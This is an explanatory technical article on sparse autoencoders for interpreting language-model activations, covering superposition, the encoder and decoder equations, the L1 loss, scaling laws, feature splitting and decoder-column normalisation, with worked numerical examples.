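# The encoder and decoder of a sparse autoencoder: weights, activation functions, biases and steering

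## What a sparse autoencoder computes

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. Its input is an activation vector, the list of numbers that the larger model computes at one layer for one token (a word or a piece of a word). Its output approximates that vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The encoder computes how much of each direction to use, and the decoder stores the directions and adds them up in those amounts.

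The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a network's behaviour from its internal computations. Most of the work concerns language models. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 138 studies in natural language processing alone.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model passes each token's vector through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that applies a non-linear function to each coordinate of a vector separately. Each of these coordinates is called a neuron. The obvious way to interpret a model is to take one neuron at a time, collect the texts on which its value is high, and look for what those texts share.

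Many neurons respond to texts that share nothing obvious. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons, one of which responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives a rough idea of how common these neurons are. GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, and only 5,203 neurons, under 2%, had an explanation that captured more than half of the variance in their activity. Some of the others may have had poor explanations rather than been polysemantic.

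*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a set of inputs. Under this definition, the inputs that activate a neuron always form a concept, and the neuron looks polysemantic only because human vocabulary has no single word for that concept.

### Superposition

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents each feature (a property of the input, such as "this text is in Arabic") as a direction in the space of activation vectors. Under the superposition hypothesis, a model also stores more features than it has neurons, so the directions cannot each line up with a separate neuron, and a single neuron responds to many features.

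In a space of d dimensions, at most d directions can be at right angles to each other, but many more can be nearly so. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) cites a lower bound on how much they must overlap. Among n unit vectors in d dimensions, with n at least d, some pair must have a cosine of at least √((n − d) / (d(n − 1))) in absolute value. For 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, this is about 0.041, or an angle of 87.6 degrees. The largest overlap in an actual set of directions may be greater.

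When one feature is active, the features that overlap with it appear slightly active too. This interference stays small if most features are absent from most inputs, because few are then active together.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect in a network small enough to inspect. They trained it to compress five synthetic features into two numbers and then recover all five. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The recovery step ended in a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. It stored more than two when the features were mostly zero, using directions that were not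 all at right angles.

In a run with twenty features and five dimensions, a network without the ReLU kept only the five most important features, however sparse the data were. A network with a ReLU and a negative bias can set small amounts of interference to zero, which a purely linear network cannot do. Superposition can be partial. In the toy networks trained in *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), all the features were equally common and important, but in narrow networks some had a sizeable vector and others almost none. In wide networks, every feature had a sizeable vector.

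Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their toy models. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) later removed one worry, about capacity, by proving that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons even if later layers read the features out only linearly. Direct evidence from real models is more limited. Liu and colleagues examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) and found that the squared overlaps between vectors shrink roughly in proportion to 1/d, as their toy model predicts. But they treated vocabulary tokens as the features and looked only at the output matrix, so the result is only indirect evidence about concepts in the middle of a model.

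Bricken and colleagues found that related features cluster together, so feature directions are not evenly spread or all nearly perpendicular. For example, features for different kinds of base64 text (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits) point in similar directions. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and argues, from a small set of human-rated semantic features, that the overlaps between directions carry information about how concepts relate.

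Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. To explain this, they give the example of a single on-off neuron and four equally likely features, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that feature's token correctly and otherwise splits its probability equally among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always splits its probability equally between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so the polysemantic neuron gives better predictions. Bricken and colleagues concluded that forcing a language model's activations to be sparse would not make its neurons interpretable, and turned to decomposing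 the activations of an already trained model.

### Activation vectors as sums of directions

The decomposition takes this form:

x ≈ b_dec + Σ f_j v_j

Here x is the activation vector, with d coordinates, and the sum runs over the n latents, the hidden units of the sparse autoencoder. Latent j contributes its decoder direction v_j, also with d coordinates, scaled by its activation f_j, which is zero or positive. The decoder bias b_dec is the same for every input. Usually n is much larger than d, and almost all the f_j are zero for any one input. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) states the underlying hypothesis in nearly the same terms, with a representation equal to a fixed matrix times a sparse, non-negative vector of feature values.

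One latent from Bricken and colleagues, for example, fires mostly on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which its activation exceeds 5. Its decoder direction has coefficients of magnitude 0.1 or more on 27 neurons. The single neuron whose activity correlates best with the latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone inspecting neurons one by one would have missed the Arabic feature.

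The idea of writing data as a sparse sum comes from neuroscience. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, described a patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of learned basis functions. They chose the functions and weights to minimise the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty for spreading activity over many weights. One penalty they tried, the sum of the weights' absolute values, was later used in the first sparse autoencoders for language models. The procedure learned 192 functions from 16 × 16-pixel patches of natural scenes. Most were small, oriented patterns much like those that activate simple cells in the visual cortex of mammals. The procedure also recovered the known sparse components of artificial images, even when the components overlapped.

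Methods of this kind are called sparse dictionary learning. The set of directions is the dictionary, and a dictionary with more directions than the data have dimensions is overcomplete. An overcomplete dictionary offers many ways to write the same vector, and the sparsity requirement selects one. Olshausen and Field (1997) point out in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* that the map from input to weights cannot be purely linear, because a sparse code uses only the directions that an input needs.

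Those weights are hard to find. Olshausen and Field ran a separate optimisation for every image, and finding the sparsest weights exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. A sparse autoencoder replaces the search with a single matrix multiplication followed by a simple non-linear function. Bricken and colleagues chose this cruder method because it scales to very large datasets (they trained on 8 billion activation vectors) and because a more powerful search might find features that the language model itself cannot extract. An encoder built much like an MLP layer should be about as good as the model at picking features out of superposition.

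### The forward pass

In the design of Bricken and colleagues, the autoencoder turns an input x into a reconstruction x̂ in six steps:

1. Subtract the decoder bias: x − b_dec.
2. Multiply by the encoder matrix W_enc. Each row e_j of this matrix is an encoder direction, and the multiplication takes its dot product with the centred input.
3. Add the encoder bias b_enc, one number per latent. The result is the list of pre-activations.
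4. Apply ReLU, which sets the negative pre-activations to zero and leaves the latent activations f.
5. Multiply by the decoder matrix W_dec. Its columns are the decoder directions v_j, so this step adds up the active directions in proportion to their activations.
6. Add the decoder bias back.

In one line each for encoder and decoder:

f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The sizes below are those of the autoencoder that Bricken and colleagues analysed most closely, with d = 512 and n = 4,096.

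| Object | Shape | Count of numbers | Learned in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input x | d | 512 | no |
| Encoder matrix W_enc | n × d | 2,097,152 | yes |
| Encoder bias b_enc | n | 4,096 | yes |
| Latent activations f | n | 4,096 | no |
| Decoder matrix W_dec | d × n | 2,097,152 | yes |
| Decoder bias b_dec | d | 512 | yes |
| Reconstruction x̂ | d | 512 | no |

This autoencoder has 2dn + n + d learned parameters, or 4,198,912. Almost all of them are in the two matrices, so the autoencoder's size grows with the product of d and n. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) lists autoencoders with 2,304 input coordinates and 16,384 latents, which have about 75.5 million parameters each by the same formula. Older autoencoders often used one matrix as the transpose of the other, which their shapes allow, but here training adjusts the two separately.

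Many later designs skip the subtraction of b_dec in the first step. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) both use f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc). This change does not alter what the network can compute. Multiplying out the version with the subtraction gives W_enc x + (b_enc − W_enc b_dec). The term in brackets is a list of n constants, which a freely learned encoder bias can match. The two versions can still behave differently during training.

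### The training loss

Training adjusts the matrices and biases to lower a loss with two parts, averaged over many activation vectors:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_j

The first part is the squared reconstruction error, which is the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂ over all d coordinates. The second part is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latent activations times a constant λ that the researcher sets. A larger λ yields fewer and weaker activations and a worse reconstruction. Values of λ from different papers are not always directly comparable. Bricken and colleagues, for example, take the mean of the squared differences over coordinates rather than their sum, which changes the balance between the two parts by a factor of d.

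The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the number of latents that are nonzero on an input, usually averaged over many inputs. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. Their largest had 33,554,432 latents and an average L0 below 300, so fewer than one latent in 100,000 was active on a typical token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

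A low loss means that the autoencoder reconstructs its inputs well with little total activation. As Lamsiyah and colleagues stress, it does not show that the latents match the features that the larger model uses. Nobody has the true list of features for a real language model to compare them with. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* offers partial reassurance. It proves that, if the data contain every combination of features, any dictionary with an efficient trade-off between size and sparsity must either equal the true one or use at least twice as many features on some inputs. But the theorem assumes an exact decomposition, while trained autoencoders leave an error, and ordinary text is unlikely to contain every combination.

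### An example with three latents

An example with d = 2 and n = 3 is small enough to work by hand. The decoder directions are v_1 = (1, 0), v_2 = (0, 1) and v_3 = (−0.6, −0.8), each of length 1. The encoder is the decoder's transpose, so each encoder direction equals its decoder direction. The bias b_enc is zero and b_dec is (1, 1).

For the input x = (3, 1), subtracting b_dec gives (2, 0). The pre-activations are the dot products of this vector with the three encoder directions, which are 2, 0 and −1.2. ReLU changes these to 2, 0 and 0. The decoder computes 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0), and adding b_dec gives (3, 1). L0 is 1, and the reconstruction is exact, so the loss of 2λ comes entirely from the penalty.

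The value −1.2 is interference. The centred input lies along v_1, but v_3 has a dot product of −0.6 with v_1, so the third latent also has a nonzero value before the ReLU. Without the ReLU, the decoder would add an error of −1.2 × (−0.6, −0.8) = (0.72, 0.96) to the reconstruction, giving a squared error of 1.44.

ReLU removes only negative interference. For x = (2, 0), the centred input is (1, −1) and the pre-activations are 1, −1 and 0.2. The third latent now stays on at 0.2, the reconstruction is (1.88, 0.84), and the squared error is 0.72. The same decoder directions could reproduce the input exactly, with activations of 1.75 on the first latent and 1.25 on the third. The loss would then be 3λ, all of it from the penalty, which is lower than the encoder's loss of 0.72 + 1.2λ for any λ below 0.4. The encoder misses this solution because its single multiplication measures each direction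 separately and ignores how the directions overlap.

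## The decoder: how many directions, and at what scale

The error in the last example came from the encoder, because the decoder directions could have reproduced the input exactly. Designing the decoder means choosing how many directions it has and how long each one is.

### Why the decoder is linear

The decoder has no activation function, so latent j contributes f_j v_j to the reconstruction whichever other latents are active. This design follows the linear representation hypothesis. A decoder with extra non-linear layers could probably reconstruct the autoencoder's inputs more accurately, but each latent's effect would then depend on the others, and no single direction would describe it.

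Because the contributions add, researchers can remove one without changing the others. Bricken and colleagues computed a latent's activation on each token, subtracted its contribution, f_j v_j, from the activation vector, and then ran the rest of the language model. When they did this for the Arabic-script latent on a short Arabic text, the model got worse at predicting the Arabic tokens and better at predicting a full stop.

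Researchers call the columns of W_dec the dictionary because they are a fixed set of entries, the same for every input. The activations change from token to token and indicate which entries a particular vector uses, and how much of each. The encoder is not part of the dictionary, since a slower and more exact search could replace it and use the same columns.

Most decoder columns involve many neurons. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replicated the work of Bricken and colleagues on another one-layer model and reported his measurements in a comment published with their paper. A single neuron accounted well for 4% of his decoder columns, and two to ten neurons for another 4%. The remaining 92% were spread over many neurons.

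### Why the dictionary is wider than its input

Any d linearly independent columns can reconstruct every vector with d coordinates exactly, as long as the coefficients may be negative. But each vector then has only one possible set of coefficients, and usually almost all of them are nonzero. An overcomplete dictionary has more than d columns, so the same vector can have several sets of coefficients, some of them sparse. It can also give each feature its own direction even if the larger model stores more than d features.

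The ratio n/d is the expansion factor. Nobody knows in advance how many features a layer holds, so Bricken and colleagues tried expansion factors from 1 to 256 on the same layer of 512 neurons, giving dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. The wider dictionaries had more latents, including ones that fire on rarer inputs, and they concluded that they had not found all the features of even a one-layer model.

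For an expansion factor r, the encoder and decoder matrices together hold 2rd² weights. Bricken and colleagues gave the example of an MLP layer with 10,000 neurons and an expansion factor of 100, which gives a million latents and 2 × 10,000 × 1,000,000 weights, or 20 billion. They added that many features are rare, so the autoencoder might have to process a substantial fraction of the language model's training text, and that training it could take more compute than training the language model.

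Within a year, two groups had trained autoencoders with well over a million latents. Templeton and colleagues' largest had about 34 million, but roughly 65% of them were dead, meaning that they did not fire once in a sample of 10 million tokens. Their next smaller autoencoder had about 4 million latents, and 35% were dead. An eightfold increase in width therefore yielded only about 4.3 times as many working latents.

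Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. At this size, the decoder takes less compute to run than the encoder, because a sparse multiplication needs only the columns of the active latents. The encoder still has to compute all 16 million pre-activations to determine which latents are active.

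Gao and colleagues tested how much of GPT-4's behaviour the reconstructions preserved by replacing the original activations with them. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. The same autoencoder scores 98.2% on a more common measure, which uses a model with the activations set to zero as its baseline. Zeroing the activations does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores highly.

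The public suites of 2025 and 2026 are mostly narrower than these two record attempts. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* compares several of them and lists a largest width of 256K for Gemma Scope 2, Google's suite for its Gemma 3 models. However, Google's model card for part of the suite, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, lists widths up to 1M. The table follows Google's card.

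| Suite | Language models | Latents per autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | 16k, 64k, 256k, 1m |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | 32K, 64K, 80K |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3, instruction-tuned | 16K, 65K |

The widths are modest partly because a suite contains many autoencoders. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model in the last row, has 28 layers, and the suite covers three positions in each, so a full set at a single width and sparsity is 84 autoencoders. Google generally recommends the 64k or 256k versions of its own suite.

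### How the error depends on width and sparsity

Gao and colleagues measured what extra width buys. Their autoencoders use TopK, an activation function that keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero, so that k fixes L0 directly. They trained autoencoders of many sizes on GPT-4 activations and fitted one formula, called a joint scaling law, to the reconstruction error:

L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k ln k + β_n ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

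The error L is relative to that of always predicting the average activation vector, which would score 1. With the fitted values filled in and the terms collected into powers, the formula becomes:

L(n, k) ≈ 0.61 · k^0.26 · n^−(0.017 + 0.042 ln k) + 0.27 · k^−0.085

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second does not contain n, so it is a floor that a wider dictionary cannot lower.

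| Coefficient | Fitted value | What the sign means |
|---|---|---|
| α | −0.50 | The constant in front of the first term is below 1; it sets the level and no trend |
| β_n | −0.017 | More latents lower the error, though only very slightly when k = 1 |
| γ | −0.042 | Extra width helps more when more latents are active |
| β_k | 0.26 | Taken alone, more active latents would raise the error; γ outweighs this once n exceeds about 490 |
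| ζ | −1.32 | The constant in front of the floor is below 1; again, no trend |
| η | −0.085 | The floor gets lower as more latents are active |

A larger k makes reconstruction easier at any realistic width, even though β_k is positive, because the full exponent of k in the first term is 0.26 − 0.042 ln n. For a million latents, this is about −0.32.

With k = 32, the formula gives an error of 0.42 for 131,072 latents and 0.36 for eight times as many. The floor accounts for about 0.20 of both figures. Raising k to 128 with the smaller dictionary gives 0.34, so quadrupling the number of active latents reduces the error more than multiplying the total number by eight. Halving the first term by increasing only the total number takes about 71 times as many latents at k = 32 and about 23 times as many at k = 128.

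Wider dictionaries also need more training. On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for the error to stop falling grew roughly as n^0.65. Since the compute per token is roughly proportional to n, eight times the width needs about 31 times the compute. Gao and colleagues note that this exponent cannot hold forever, because each latent would eventually receive almost no tokens to learn from. Templeton and colleagues looked for the best way to split a fixed compute budget between width and training steps, and found that the best width grew somewhat faster with the budget than the best number of steps.

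The floor surprised Gao and colleagues, who had not been sure that one should exist. They suggest that part of each activation vector may be unstructured noise, which no dictionary can compress well. The formula holds only while k is far below d. In GPT-2 small, where d is 768, the trends departed noticeably from it at k = 512, and many of the latents there were active on a large share of tokens. At k = 32, autoencoders trained on larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error.

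### Perfect reconstruction without explanation

A better score on error and sparsity does not necessarily mean a better dictionary. Gao and colleagues point to the extreme case of an infinitely wide autoencoder with k = 1. Suppose its dictionary has a unit-length column in every direction. For any input x, one of the columns is then x/‖x‖. If we ignore the decoder bias for simplicity, an activation of ‖x‖ on this column reproduces x exactly, so the error is zero with only one active latent.

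A dictionary with a separate latent for every input direction would not explain the inputs, because it would label each vector without breaking it into parts that recur in other vectors. Two inputs would share a latent only if their vectors were exactly parallel. No single latent would represent Arabic text, for example, because nearly every Arabic token would have its own.

Real dictionaries are far from this limit. A single column at an angle θ to the input leaves an error of sin²θ times the input's squared length, so an error of at most 10% requires sin²θ ≤ 0.1. In 512 dimensions, at most ½ · 0.1^255.5 of all directions are this close to a given column, so covering every direction would take more than 10^255 columns. Activation vectors do not fill the whole space, so covering them would take fewer columns, but the number is still a reason not to expect k = 1 to work at practical sizes.

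The same problem exists in a milder form at finite widths. When the decoder has more columns, the choice of active latents can carry more information about the input, so the error can fall without the latents becoming more meaningful. Gao and colleagues therefore consider it unfair to compare autoencoders of different widths by error alone.

They added other tests, mostly on GPT-2 small. One measured how well the best single latent could predict the answer in each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks. Others measured whether short text patterns could predict when a latent fires, and whether removing a latent affected only a few of the model's output tokens. Wider dictionaries generally did better on all of these, so the extra latents seem to be useful at the sizes researchers use.

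### Feature splitting

When the dictionary grows, several narrower latents often replace a single latent from the smaller one. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. Their autoencoder with 512 latents had one latent for base64 text, which fired on every token of such strings. Their autoencoder with 4,096 latents had three base64 latents, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

Of the three latents at the middle size, one fires mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third responds to base64 that encodes ordinary ASCII text, a pattern the researchers found only after decoding the strings. The split also affects the model's predictions. The digit latent makes another digit less likely to come next, because the tokenizer would already have merged two neighbouring digits into one token.

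In another example, the smallest dictionary has a latent for the word "the" in mathematical text, which raises the probability of general words such as "denominator" and "remainder". The dictionary with 16,384 latents has one for "the" in machine learning, which raises the probability of "dataset" and "classifier", and another for "the" in abstract algebra, which does the same for "quotient" and "subgroup". Some of the finer latents combine parts of several coarser ones, so the latents do not form a strict hierarchy.

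Bricken and colleagues conjecture that the language model has an ideal set of features, many of them in tight clusters of similar directions. A small dictionary has too few columns to give each member its own, so it learns one direction for the whole cluster. On this view, the exact choice of n is not critical, and a narrow dictionary summarizes a wide one. Such a summary could be useful for very large models. They also note that some features may be curved surfaces rather than single directions, in which case a linear decoder could keep splitting them without ever reaching a final list.

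The sparsity penalty may also cause some of the splitting. Suppose a model represents "the" and the subject of physics by perpendicular unit vectors a and b. For the word "the" in a physics text, the activation vector is a + b. A dictionary with a column for each uses two latents at activation 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with a single column along a + b, scaled to length 1, uses one latent at activation √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ.

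The combined column gives a lower training loss, but covering 100 words in 100 subjects this way takes 10,000 columns instead of 200, so only a wide dictionary has room for it. Such splitting would reflect the training loss rather than the language model. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge this concern but think the model itself probably represents some combinations separately, because separate features allow sharper predictions than adding one effect for "the" to another for physics.

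Splitting may also make a dictionary's reconstructions less reliable. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared 16K and 65K dictionaries on the attention outputs of Qwen3-1.7B, at the same L0. With the wider dictionary's reconstructions in place, the model recovered its original performance less consistently from layer to layer. The paper suggests that the wider dictionary broke stable features into less consistent pieces, or that specific latents took over part of the activity of broader ones, but did not test either explanation.

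### Why the length of a column needs fixing

The number of columns leaves open how long each one should be, and the reconstruction cannot settle this. Halving a latent's activation and doubling its column leaves its contribution unchanged:

(f_j / 2)(2 v_j) = f_j v_j

Training can make this change by halving the encoder direction e_j and the latent's encoder bias. This halves the pre-activation and therefore the activation, since ReLU(z/2) = ReLU(z)/2. The reconstruction error and L0 stay the same, but the L1 penalty on this latent falls by half.

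In the earlier example, the input (3, 1) gave the first latent an activation of 2, with the column (1, 0), and the whole loss was the penalty of 2λ. An activation of 1 with the column (2, 0) gives the same perfect reconstruction with a loss of λ, and an activation of 0.002 with the column (1000, 0) gives a loss of 0.002λ. If the columns can grow without limit, the penalty can shrink towards zero without any latent becoming inactive, so it no longer encourages sparsity. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain in *Jumping Ahead* that an autoencoder with an L1 penalty therefore needs a further constraint, and two are common.

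### Columns of length one

Bricken and colleagues keep every decoder column at length 1. The activation f_j then equals the length of the contribution f_j v_j, so a smaller activation always means a smaller contribution, even when comparing different latents.

The simplest way to keep the decoder's columns at length 1 is to rescale them after each ordinary training step. Bricken and colleagues started with this method and found a problem with Adam, their optimiser. For each weight, Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient, and sets the step size by dividing the first average by the square root of the second. Rescaling cancels any change in a column's length, but the part of the gradient that produced this change is already included in the averages.

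For example, suppose the column is v = (0.6, 0.8), and that lengthening it would lower the loss but turning it would not. Plain gradient descent moves the column along its own direction, and rescaling puts it back where it was. Adam's first step, however, has the same size in every coordinate, regardless of the gradient's size there. With a step size of 0.1, the column moves to (0.7, 0.9), and rescaling gives about (0.614, 0.789). The column has turned by one degree, although turning it doesn't lower the loss. In later steps, the part of the gradient along the column also inflates Adam's running average of squared gradients, which makes the useful part of each step smaller.

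The fix is to remove the component of the gradient g that lies along the column before Adam receives it:

g′ = g − (g · v_j) v_j

In the example, this leaves a gradient of zero, so the column does not change. Bricken and colleagues report a small but real reduction in total loss. Gao and colleagues adopted the same correction. They still rescale the columns after each step, because even a step at right angles to a column makes it slightly longer.

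### A penalty weighted by column length

The other remedy leaves the columns free and changes the penalty. An April 2024 update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish their work, gives the new loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_j ‖v_j‖

The penalty now weights each activation by the length of its decoder column. Halving f_j and doubling v_j leaves the product f_j ‖v_j‖ unchanged, so rescaling them this way no longer lowers the penalty. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call this the reparameterisation-invariant L1 penalty.

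Templeton and colleagues used this penalty for their Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoders. After training, they treated v_j / ‖v_j‖ as the direction of latent j and f_j ‖v_j‖ as its activation. This rescaling gives every decoder column length 1 without changing the reconstructions or the loss. For a ReLU autoencoder, the two remedies therefore have the same best solutions and differ only in how training reaches them. That difference can matter in practice. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues switched one of their designs to the weighted penalty, they no longer had to reset dead latents during training.

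Anyone who uses a published decoder should check whether its columns have a fixed length. If they don't, a raw activation of 3 on one latent may contribute less than an activation of 1 on another, and the effect of adding a column to a running model's activations depends on that column's length.

Neither remedy fixes the scale of the inputs. If every activation vector becomes twice as long, and the autoencoder's activations and biases double to match, the squared error grows fourfold but the penalty only doubles, so the same λ gives the penalty half its former weight relative to the error. Templeton and colleagues therefore rescaled their inputs so that the average squared length equaled d, and they note that their λ of 5 is meaningful only with this scaling.

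Autoencoders without an L1 penalty have less need of either remedy. Halving the activations does not reduce a penalty that counts active latents, because the same latents remain active. TopK has no penalty, and Gao and colleagues describe columns of length 1 as optional there but kept them because the error was slightly lower. When columns have equal length, the latents with the k largest activations also contribute most to the reconstruction. Otherwise, TopK could discard a latent with a small activation and a long column even if it contributed more than one it kept.

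## The encoder: why it is not the decoder's mirror image

The encoder must estimate how much of each decoder column an input contains. The simplest encoder is the decoder's transpose, which takes the dot product of the input with each column. The example with three latents used this encoder and reconstructed one of its two inputs badly. Most designs therefore train the encoder's weights separately.

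### Searching for the best activations

For a fixed decoder, the best activations for an input x are those that minimise

½‖x − b_dec − W_dec f‖² + λ R(f)

with no f_j below zero. R(f) is a penalty for using many latents, such as the sum of the activations or the number of nonzero ones. The ½ only simplifies the algebra. This minimisation is the sparse coding problem.

Trying every combination of columns is impractical because a dictionary of 4,096 columns has about 11 billion sets of three and more than 10^29 sets of ten. Practical methods instead find a solution step by step. Matching pursuit, which *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) builds into an autoencoder, picks the column that best matches the input, subtracts its contribution, and repeats on what remains.

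The subtraction makes a large difference in the earlier example. The columns were v_1 = (1, 0), v_2 = (0, 1) and v_3 = (−0.6, −0.8), and the input minus b_dec was (1, −1).

| Step | Latent chosen | Activation added | What remains | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | none | (1, −1) | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | (0, −1) | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.8 | (0.48, −0.36) | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.48 | (0, −0.36) | 0.13 |
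| 4 | 3 | 0.29 | (0.17, −0.13) | 0.05 |

The totals approach the exact solution of 1.75 on latent 1 and 1.25 on latent 3, where the single-pass encoder gave 1 and 0.2. Latent 3's dot product with the original input is only 0.2 because the part of the input along v_1 contributes −0.6. The first step removes that part, which raises the dot product to 0.8.

A search like this has to start again for every activation vector, so a sparse autoencoder uses a single pass through its encoder instead. Researchers call this amortised inference because the computation used to train the encoder is spread over all the inputs it later processes.

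### One step from zero

*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) derives the usual encoder from the proximal gradient method, a standard method for sparse coding. Each iteration first moves the activations in the direction that reduces the reconstruction error, ignoring the sparsity penalty. The proximal step then finds activations that are close to that result but have a low penalty. Repeating this many times gives an algorithm called ISTA, and FISTA is a faster version of it.

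The gradient of the reconstruction term with respect to f is W_decᵀ(W_dec f + b_dec − x). If the method starts from f = 0 and takes a step of size 1, the first part gives

u = W_decᵀ(x − b_dec)

These are the pre-activations of an encoder whose weight matrix is the transpose of the decoder's. The proximal step then minimises ½‖f − u‖² + λ R(f) over f, and the form of the penalty R determines the activation function.

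If the penalty is the sum of the activations, the loss for each latent is ½(f_j − u_j)² + λf_j, which is smallest at f_j = u_j − λ, or at zero if u_j − λ is negative. If the penalty counts the nonzero activations, the loss is λ when f_j = u_j and ½u_j² when f_j = 0, so keeping f_j = u_j gives the lower loss when u_j is above √(2λ).

| Penalty on non-negative activations | Result of the proximal step | Activation function |
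|---|---|---|
| λ times their sum | max(u_j − λ, 0) | ReLU, shifted by λ |
| λ times the number that are not zero | u_j if it is at least √(2λ), otherwise 0 | JumpReLU with threshold √(2λ) |
| None for up to k nonzero activations; more are forbidden | the k largest u_j, with any negative ones set to 0 | TopK |

Allowing negative activations in the last row gives AbsTopK, the variant that Zhu and colleagues propose.

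One step from zero gives only an approximate solution. To improve it, Zhu and colleagues replace W_decᵀ with a separate matrix W_enc and −W_decᵀ b_dec with a separate vector b_enc, and train both. The result is the encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder. The shift by λ in the first row needs no separate term, since an encoder bias of −λ has the same effect.

The untrained step is especially rough for wide dictionaries. Gradient steps reliably lower the reconstruction error only if their size is below 2/L, where L is the largest eigenvalue of W_decᵀW_dec. When the columns have length 1, the eigenvalues add up to n and at most d of them are nonzero, so L is at least n/d. With an expansion factor of 8, the step size should be below ¼. A step of size 1 can overshoot because many overlapping columns respond to the same part of the input, so the decoder adds that part several times. The activation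 function removes some of this excess, and training has to correct the rest.

### Separating two overlapping directions

An example with two columns in a plane shows how training can improve on the transpose. Let v_1 = (1, 0) and v_2 = (0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1, and their dot product is 0.8.

Suppose the encoder is the transpose of the decoder, without biases, and the input is v_1. The pre-activations are 1 and 0.8, so latent 2 fires strongly even though the input consists only of latent 1's direction. The reconstruction is (1.64, 0.48) instead of (1, 0).

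Now take the encoder directions e_1 = (1, −4/3) and e_2 = (0, 5/3). Their dot products with the columns are:

| | v_1 | v_2 |
|---|---|---|
| e_1 | 1 | 0 |
| e_2 | 0 | 1 |

Each latent now responds only to its own decoder column, so the encoder gives the correct activations for any combination of the two columns. Each encoder direction is perpendicular to the other latent's decoder column and has a cosine of only 0.6 with its own. The decoder columns are about 37 degrees apart, while the encoder directions are about 143 degrees apart.

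Removing the interference completely makes the encoder more sensitive to noise. Both encoder directions have length 5/3, so independent noise in the coordinates of x produces pre-activation noise with a standard deviation 5/3 times as large as with the transpose. For two unit columns with cosine c, this factor is 1/√(1 − c²), which is about 3.2 at c = 0.95 and about 7.1 at c = 0.99. When columns are this close, an encoder that leaves some interference may have a smaller error.

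This exact solution cannot work for every latent in an overcomplete dictionary. It requires e_i · v_j to be 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise, so W_enc W_dec must be the n × n identity matrix. The identity has rank n, but the product has rank at most d, because W_dec has only d rows. In the plane, for example, adding a third column v_3 would require e_1 to be perpendicular to both v_2 and v_3. Unless v_2 and v_3 are parallel, only the zero vector is perpendicular to both, and it cannot satisfy e_1 · v_1 = 1.

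The rank limit also sets a minimum on the average interference. If every latent responds to its own column with strength 1, the squared entries of W_enc W_dec add up to at least n²/d, and the diagonal contributes only n. The root mean square of the other entries is therefore at least √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))), whatever the encoder's weights. This equals the lower bound on the largest overlap between n directions, again about 0.041 for 4,096 latents in 512 dimensions. A dictionary whose columns are spread evenly already reaches this minimum with the transpose as its encoder. Separate encoder weights are more useful when the columns form clusters, because training can then reduce interference between close neighbours while increasing it slightly elsewhere.

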